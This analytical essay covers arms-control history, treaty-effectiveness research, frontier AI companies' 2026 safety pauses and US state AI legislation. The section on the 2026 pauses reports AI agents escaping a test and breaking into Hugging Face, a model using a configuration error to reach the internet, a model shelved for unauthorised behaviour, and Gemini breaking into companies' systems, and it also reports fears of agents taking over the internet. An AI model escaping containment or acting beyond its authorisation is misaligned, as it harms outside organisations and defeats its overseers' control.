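| **Successful or mostly successful** | 26 | Blinding lasers, nuclear-free zones, chemical weapons |
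| **Mixed, or some success** | 3 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
| **Short-lived, or later collapsed** | 6 | Battleships, missile defences |
| **Failed** | 6 | Crossbows, submarine warfare |
| **Unknown** | 3 | Ancient bans |

On this count, 63% of the attempts with a known outcome succeeded. That is much better than a pessimist would predict, but the figure covers only weapons that somebody tried to limit, and Scharre and Lamberth say that states usually compete without any limits. The count also gives a ban on weapons on the moon the same weight as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that bans covering places such as the moon and Antarctica succeeded only where weapons had little military value.

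They argue that an agreement succeeds when it is both desirable and feasible. It is desirable if states consider the weapon more horrible than useful, and the weapon's military value matters most in that judgment. It is feasible if the line is clear, states can keep to it in practice, each can tell whether the others are complying, and few states have to agree. The rule "no gas" worked better than rules that allowed submarines and bombers to attack only some targets, because states at war expanded the list of targets. An agreement's legal status made little difference. States held back mainly because they feared that the enemy would retaliate in kind.

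These explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them independently, because Scharre and Lamberth knew how each case had ended when they judged how useful the weapon had been. The journal version, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), treats success as a spectrum, which is realistic but means that two careful readers could rate the same treaty differently.

Ratings of success can also become outdated. Scharre and Lamberth rated the American and Russian limits on strategic weapons "successful" and the landmine ban "generally successful". New START has since expired, and five countries have left the landmine treaty. Any agreement still in force when researchers rate it may collapse later, so the success rate is probably too high.

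### One case, two lessons

Maas includes Japan's long retreat from firearms, as do Scharre and Lamberth. During the invasion of Korea in 1592, tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns. After Tokugawa Ieyasu took control of Japan in 1603, his government moved the gunsmiths to one city, required official permission for every order, and paid them whether or not they made anything. Production fell to at most a few hundred guns a year, in a country with half a million samurai.

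Scharre and Lamberth code this case as a success that lasted about 250 years. If they are right, a society gave up one of the most effective weapons of its age for all that time, and the case is among the best evidence that restraint can last.

But the Tokugawa had just won a civil war and faced no imminent invasion by a nearby rival with a comparable army. Guns threatened them mainly in the hands of their own subjects, so limiting production protected their power. The table itself gives their motive as keeping political control. If the case is coded as a monopoly, it offers little evidence about how rivals behave.

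Japan's experience from 1853 is evidence for the pessimists. That year Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy sailed into Tokyo Bay with 64-pound guns. The cannon defending the coast were more than 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds. The Tokugawa government fell in 1867, and by the end of the century Japan was a major military power. This fits Dafoe's account of competition, in which a group can ignore a technology until another group's use of it becomes a threat.

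### What treaties change

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) assessed treaties by combining the results of many studies, much as medical researchers do with drug trials. They searched 24,096 records, found 224 statistical studies of agreements among more than two countries, and combined the results of 82 of them, covering 53 treaties.

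One study might measure pollution and another child labour, so each result was converted to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This shows how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large it is. For example, a 2% fall in pollution with a standard error of half a percentage point scores 4, while a 20% fall with a standard error of ten points scores 2.

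Hoffman and colleagues found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but they found no measurable effect from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea or security. Poirier and Hoffman add in their policy summary, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that researchers have studied many of these treaties too little to show a benefit. An average can also hide successes such as the ozone treaty. Some treaties were associated with worse outcomes, such as more child labour under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

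Among treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion was the only design feature associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no such association. This seems to conflict with Scharre and Lamberth's view that verification is important, but both can be right if the risk of detection deters violations only when a violator who is caught loses something, as in Coe and Vaynman's model.

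The result doesn't prove that adding penalties would make a weak treaty work. States may accept penalties only when they already intend to comply, and refuse to sign otherwise. Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement, according to Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, perhaps because members have their own reasons to keep trading.

Poirier also says that treaties with fewer than about five countries seem to have more effect than those with hundreds. That is mildly encouraging for AI, where an agreement among a few states could cover most frontier developers. But the review excluded treaties between two countries, so it left out the American-Soviet missile agreements, which are the closest precedents for a bargain between the United States and China.

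In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman reports that treaties had the largest effects when researchers measured from the date of signing, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from the date a treaty came into force. He and his colleagues infer that negotiating changes behaviour more than law does. Alternatively, states may sign treaties when they have already decided to change.

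### States that sign what they would do anyway

Selection bias can make a treaty look effective when it has no effect. Imagine 100 states, 85 that don't want a bomb and 15 that do. All 85 of the uninterested states join a treaty against bombs, as do five of the states that want one. Suppose that 60% of the states that want a bomb try to build one, whether or not they have joined. Three of the 90 members then try, or about 3%, compared with six of the ten non-members, or 60%. Membership appears to prevent almost all attempts, even though joining did not change what any state did.

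Political scientists have argued over how much of this happens in practice. Beth Simmons found that governments that accepted a commitment under the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments tended to keep it. Jana von Stein replied that the commitment mostly attracted countries already likely to comply. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. They also disputed von Stein's statistical method and argued that selection explained little of the difference between her results and Simmons's.

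The same problem affects research on the most important arms treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because states choose whether to join. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to allow for this choice and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, they think the treaty works because shared information reduces each state's uncertainty about the others and gives states more to lose by cheating, and because domestic politics helps keep governments to their promise. The page adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

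Researchers disagree about how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports a table by Fuhrmann and Lupu of 13 statistical studies with varying results, and discusses whether statistics can settle the question. Almost every state has joined the treaty. Of the four that never did, India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and the fourth is South Sudan. This group is too small and unusual to make a good comparison. And if the treaty made suppliers more careful about selling nuclear technology to any state, comparing members with non-members would miss that benefit because it would affect both groups.

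Fuhrmann and Lupu's finding is therefore fairly good evidence that the treaty helped, but it can't show how much. Most of the states it covers also had no nuclear weapons to give up, whereas AI developers would have to limit something they already sell.

### How AI scores on the recurring conditions

Several conditions recur in these studies and in the individual cases. The table scores frontier AI on each. The scores are judgements, not measurements.

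| Condition that favours restraint | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Holding back costs the actor little** | Poor | Developers can sell each improvement, and states expect military advantage |
| **Few people depend on the technology yet** | Poor | Companies, governments and AI researchers themselves already use it |
| **People regard it with horror** | Mixed | Fear of disaster competes with everyday usefulness |
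| **The limit is clear** | Mixed | A cap on compute is simple, but nobody knows where danger begins |
| **Few actors have to agree** | Fairly good | Few developers can afford frontier training, though cheaper methods could add more |
| **Others can detect violations** | Mixed | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| **Rivals can answer a violation in kind** | Mixed | A rival can resume racing, unless the cheat already has a decisive lead |
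| **Violators pay a penalty** | Poor between states | No treaty sets penalties for exceeding a limit on frontier AI |

The poor scores matter more because Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's value the most important influence on whether states want to limit it, and Poirier and Hoffman single out enforcement. Having fairly few developers makes bargaining easier but doesn't give any of them a reason to accept less profit or power.

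Narrower limits score better than a general halt. Scharre and Lamberth write that "no AI" would be as vague as a late 19th-century promise not to industrialise, yet states did limit particular products of industry, such as poison gas. Scharre and Lamberth suggest similar limits for AI that others could check from outside. For example, states could ban all small armed drones rather than only intelligent ones, because a software update could make a permitted drone intelligent.

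They also suggest restricting large-scale compute. In 2022 they thought it unclear whether research using enormous amounts of compute was worth the cost. Companies have since bet heavily that it is, so a cap would now restrain more of the work that matters and meet more resistance.

Governments can change some of these scores. Scharre and Lamberth note that export controls on chip-making equipment may keep production concentrated, which would make a later agreement easier to enforce. But a country that loses access has a reason to build its own industry, and if it succeeds, the states that imposed the controls will have less power to limit AI than before.

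## What AI developers did when caution cost them

Frontier developers can sell almost any improvement in their models, so a company that holds back loses revenue and may fall behind its competitors. The leading companies have promised since 2023 to be careful, and in 2026 two of them stopped work they wanted to do. Their conduct is a direct test of how much a company will give up for safety when no law forces it to.

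### Promises from 2023 to early 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023. The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading company publicly agreed. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

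In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, he says, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right, but his argument doesn't show that companies would have paused if the models had been worth studying.

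In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine others joined later. They promised to test models before release and share information about risks, but none promised to slow development. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half, and just 17% for protecting model weights. Some companies may have protected their weights without disclosing how, which would lower their scores, but rivals can't rely on promises they can't check.

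Anthropic made a more demanding promise in September 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy tied more capable models to stricter safeguards. In early 2025 it delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet after safety staff warned, days before the planned launch, that the model might give dangerous detail about biological weapons. The delay did Anthropic little harm. Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI* reports that Amodei told the staff to take the time they needed, and that the model turned out to be less risky than they had feared.

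Anthropic had also committed in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards, including tests that would give early warning of danger, before it trained a model that needed the third level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic released such a model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 without those detailed tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024, so Anthropic had changed the commitment before the release to which it would have applied.

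Other promises depended on what rivals did. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development for a model with "Critical" capability. But it lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Anthropic's policy had included a similar provision since 2024.

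A company might reasonably want to be able to relax its precautions if a competitor releases a system that poses the same danger, since its own caution would then achieve little. But if every company can do this, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them, and each company decides for itself whether a rival has lowered it.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now hold back dangerous AI only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios. This is close to the rule Armstrong and colleagues derived, in which a leader's caution is proportional to its lead. A company following this rule is least cautious in a close race, when its competitors also have the strongest reason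 to cut corners.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The previous November, OpenAI had asked frontier developers to agree on safety principles and ways to reduce racing, according to Das (2025) in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*.

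The Executive Brief quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called Anthropic's suggestion a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" and "perfectly timed for the IPO", the company's upcoming sale of shares to the public. He had good reason to call it cost-free when he wrote, because Anthropic had described an option it would like to have without giving anything up.

The following month, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing that process. The signatories included company leaders such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

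The statement said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it did not ask any company to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote more bluntly in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines signed partly to establish common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate, and he wanted them to start designing ways to do so before the government became involved.

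Schulman's reason is a good one if developers are in an assurance game, since a public list of senior signatories is some evidence that rivals would slow down too. That evidence is weak, though, because people could sign without their employers delaying any work.

### Pauses after the summer's incidents

The first decisions that disrupted a developer's own research followed a security failure. In July a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped using its frontier models on research computers wherever the models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later restored a more limited service and checked each type of work before letting it resume.

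On 7 August OpenAI paused some work on Astra, a forthcoming model that might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called this one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model over security.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while researchers tested smaller runs. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), stricter security had caused significant costs and delays, and new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the largest run on 28 August.

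The pause doesn't seem to have delayed OpenAI much in the market. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI's own data also show that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August (Help Net Security, 2026, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*).

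That record is only limited evidence against OpenAI. The average covers only researchers who ran experiments, so if some ran none during the pause, it could rise while the total fell. It also gives a tiny experiment the same weight as the huge run that OpenAI had postponed. But it suggests that much of the company's research continued.

In *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), the Chinese news agency 财联社 mocked OpenAI's announcement of a two-week pause in frontier model training as the latest American fashion for showing off a powerful model. It also worked out that the pause must have begun at least two weeks earlier, so it was largely over when OpenAI announced it.

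Anthropic became the second of the leading developers to disclose a pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents involving its own models. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that both companies were slowing some work "but neither is stopping".

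### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January, Amodei thought a substantial slowdown was untenable. In the essay he published on 12 September, he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

The Hugging Face incident also alarmed him. It had done little damage, but he feared that more capable agents with the same faulty aims could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months by hijacking huge numbers of computers. He thought every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

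Amodei had thought that extra time would be useless, but he changed his mind because current models are good enough for researchers to learn from them how AI goes wrong. He believed that if slowing down gave researchers another year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, they could use that time to reduce the risk greatly.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to one step, giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to employees' so that they could check its safety practices. OpenAI then made the same commitment. Amodei looked to shared limits among companies and, if possible, governments to slow development. His estimate of the danger had therefore changed more than his view of what a company should do alone. He was now willing to slow down but was waiting for others to agree, like a player in an assurance game.

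### OpenAI's second pause and the release it halted

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and had teams of agents look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and in OpenAI's own services. OpenAI repaired these and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

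The public learned only on 23 October that training had resumed. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had described other weaknesses they found in a review of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

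OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Shelving a finished model loses sales more directly than pausing research does. But business customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI might be liable for what the agent did. Askell and colleagues expected companies to be careful about faults that customers notice, so this decision is weaker evidence that a company will give up revenue to protect outsiders.

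The table lists the main actions of 2026 and their stated reasons.

| Action | What stopped | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber ability |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Incidents during tests |
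| **OpenAI, September** | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model's access to the internet |
| **OpenAI, September** | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Unauthorised behaviour |
| **Anthropic, November** | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | A higher safety standard |

### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic's November decision is the most informative because, by the company's own account, no actual or suspected incident prompted it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, announced a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic had moved the start from November to January to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, which means making a model act as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals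 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would wait longer if necessary.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and roughly an eighth to a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

These fractions assume that Anthropic's overall progress stops for six weeks. It probably doesn't, because a company can keep improving models it has already pretrained while it postpones the next round of pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another thought that an insider would expose such a public claim if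 it were false. Outsiders can't settle this, but evaluators working inside Anthropic might be able to.

The staff transfers are harder to explain as a normal part of the cycle. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Researchers working on security have less time to make models more capable, so Anthropic gives up something whether or not the delay is real.

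Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Once Anthropic has cleared a model for internal use, the wait doesn't apply to research on safety, alignment or security. Anthropic must decide which research is exempt, and a technique that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful.

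In his proposals for legislation, Amodei suggests that every developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more restraint a company will accept under a common rule than it will adopt alone.

### OpenAI's proposal to measure and limit capability

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed industry-wide limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if its abilities were vastly beyond human understanding. They wanted to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to set capability thresholds that a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show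 that people can still monitor what the model does.

To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose the model reads a passage of N tokens (words or parts of words), and gives the token that actually comes next a probability p each time. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens.

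A lower score is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for the company's models on 22 November. The figures in the table come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The last column converts each score into the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token, on the usual assumption that the logarithms are natural.

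| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.99 | 37% |
| **GPT-4** | 0.91 | 40% |
| **Model that began to solve open mathematics problems** | 0.76 | 47% |
| **Range where OpenAI expects further major abilities** | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go beyond a certain score until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that a known danger point would help developers cooperate. But OpenAI has only observed that some abilities appeared around certain scores, so it can't tell other developers that disaster begins at 0.70.

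The measure also leaves a large gap. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stop at the agreed perplexity and still make its model more powerful by training it to reason better. A limit on perplexity would need to come with tests of what the finished system can do.

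Scores are also hard to compare between companies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores because the company calculated them on its own internal code. Developers train on different data, so they would get different scores on the same text. The step from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so even a small difference in measurement could put a company on the wrong side of a limit.

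Altman and Brockman said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", and that they had taken it without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. They did not quantify the cost. Eleven days without training the most capable models surely set the company back, but only slightly compared with the months that sometimes separate the leading companies. Their better argument is that a company would lose ground each time it paused if its rivals never did.

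### Rivals and investors

By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed pauses in training. Others took narrower precautions. In September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, but said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Google initially restricted access to its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

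In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May. Google made the disclosure after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. When a developer keeps such an incident secret, its rivals may think their own safeguards are the weaker ones.

xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, during OpenAI's first pause. Musk nevertheless endorsed Amodei's September essay. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, and in September Xiaomi published the weights of its MiMo-V2.6 models after expanding their reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI had stopped. Anyone can now copy those weights, so Xiaomi couldn't withdraw the models if it later found them dangerous. None of these releases proves that a company sped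 up because a rival had paused, since all of them may have been planned beforehand.

Investors stayed interested in the companies that talked about slowing down. Anthropic went public on 19 November, two months after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. On 29 September, while OpenAI's training was still on hold, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

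Buyers of Anthropic's shares knew that its chief executive wanted a slower industry, but he did not announce the six-week delay until 11 days after the listing. The $81 billion therefore shows only that his call for pacing did not deter investors. They may have thought that short delays would barely affect profits, or that rivals would never agree to longer ones.

### The race to the top

Amodei defends building AI at Anthropic with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a company that succeeds while behaving responsibly can push its competitors to do the same. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

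OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. But the blogger thezvi thinks neither company has fully kept it, because giving evaluators the same access as an employee exposes valuable trade secrets and is expensive and annoying.

Recruitment can encourage a company to adopt a safety practice only if the hiring benefit outweighs what the company loses by adopting it. That may be true of publishing safety research or admitting evaluators, but a long delay could hurt recruitment, since ambitious researchers may prefer a company that keeps building. The race to the top therefore explains small sacrifices for safety better than large ones.

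Amodei also admits that the strategy works better for a leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic's example draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to safety. If even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate, as he believes, the gain in safety does not justify the race to superintelligence. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), the YouTuber Rob Miles thinks Anthropic is well placed to work on safety but that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. In the same article, the commentator Liron Shapira says that Anthropic's presence makes building AI seem acceptable for everyone.

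A commenter on the LessWrong post offers a calculation in Anthropic's favour. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is about 80% if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if another company does. Stopping alone is then a bad choice. But Anthropic isn't certain to finish first. If staying in the race gives it a one-in-three chance of doing so, its participation improves the odds of a good outcome by less than 7 percentage points. If its presence also speeds up the race and makes each company 7 points less likely to succeed safely, Anthropic does slightly more harm than good.

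The percentages are illustrative, but they show that the argument depends on Anthropic being considerably safer than its rivals and not speeding them up much. A company's leaders are poorly placed to judge either condition. If the leaders of three companies each believe that theirs is the safest, the same reasoning implies that all three should keep going.

### Sacrifice, repair, publicity or advantage

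OpenAI's two training pauses seem to have been mostly for repairs. Each followed a breach or a near miss, and OpenAI restarted work as it secured its systems. A company whose agents attack outsiders has good commercial reasons to fix the fault. The repairs were still valuable, because during the 11 days in September OpenAI found and closed escape routes that nobody had known about.

Suspicion that AI developers' warnings are publicity predates the pauses. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that he was frightening people to get rules that suit Anthropic. Albergotti, who had spent years assessing corporate claims, disagreed and judged that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. Even sincere warnings can benefit a company, because calling a model too powerful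 to train safely also advertises it.

OpenAI gave competitors information about its progress when it published its perplexity scores, and Anthropic took senior people away from work that would have improved its products. Neither action was ruinous, but advertising could have attracted attention with less harm to their competitive position, so a desire for publicity doesn't easily explain everything the companies did.

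Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, sees a financial motive in leading companies' warnings about open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models threaten the companies' profits, so the companies gain if they can scare governments into banning open weights. Safety standards can also favour rich companies, which can more easily afford secure data centres and hundreds of specialists.

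A limit on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI's proposed ceiling would restrict OpenAI before most of its competitors if developers set it near the next range in which OpenAI expects major new abilities. OpenAI has not said who would enforce the ceiling, and The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to Pachocki's plan.

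Anthropic's November delay and staff transfers are the best evidence of real sacrifice, because the company was free to carry on and says nothing had gone wrong. Every training pause with a stated length is far shorter than the six months requested in the 2023 letter. These delays and pauses probably have little effect on the industry as a whole. In Gan's model, rivals slow only part of the way when one company slows alone, and OpenAI responded to Anthropic's delay by proposing common standards rather than delaying its own work.

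No company has yet had to decide whether to continue a pause while a rival overtakes it. Anthropic's policy since February would let it resume development in that situation, because the company no longer promises to hold back once it has lost a significant lead.

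## Domestic law under pressure from industry and rivalry

A law could hold every developer in a country to the same limits, which no company can do by slowing down on its own. But the governments that would pass it often want those companies to grow. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first bill on frontier AI in September 2024, he noted in his veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

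### What the states proposed and what survived

The bill Newsom vetoed, SB 1047, covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have needed a way to shut such a model down and an outside audit every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of damage above $500 million. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom objected that a threshold based on size would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

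Later bills required less, and legislators or governors usually weakened them further. The Utah entry draws on Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the Colorado entry draws on the same outlet's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Measure | Main duties first proposed | What was cut | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
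| **California SB 1047** | Shutdown ability, yearly audits, no release of unreasonably dangerous models | A new state agency, and most lawsuits before any harm | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| **California SB 53** | Published safety plans, incident reports, audits from 2030 | The audits | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Safety plans, incident reports, no deployment of unreasonably dangerous models, fines up to $30 million | The deployment ban and nine-tenths of the maximum fine | Takes effect January 2027 |
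| **Colorado AI Act** | Testing and other duties for AI used in important decisions about people | Many of the safety and testing duties | Replaced, May 2026 |
| **Utah HB 286** | Safety and child-protection plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | – | Died in the state Senate, 2026 |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require large developers to disclose what they are doing. Neither law requires a company to wait before it trains or releases a model. Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes.

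Under SB 53, a company that breaks its published safety plan can face a fine. But the company can rewrite the plan if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so the law would still allow a change like the one Anthropic made before it released Claude Opus 4. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

State legislators revived audit requirements in 2026, only a year after dropping them. Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits of frontier developers, and new California laws set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The law firm thinks breaches by AI agents helped prompt the wave of state legislation. If so, legislators acted once they had seen something go wrong. Collingridge expected control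 to get harder as an industry grew, and these laws are a modest counterexample, though an audit costs a developer much less than a delay.

### Washington against the states

The federal government has spent more effort on stopping state AI laws than on passing its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress through a December 2025 executive order, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

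Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law. He may well be right, but pressure on states can work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its act while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were still pending, though the lawsuits were probably not the only reason, since its governor had doubted the original law from the start. In Utah, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that HB 286 was "an unfixable bill". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a senator of his own party with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

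Companies say they need one rulebook. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but also restrict the personal data needed to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Such conflicts are a real problem for a small business. His association also claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue, an estimate that depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

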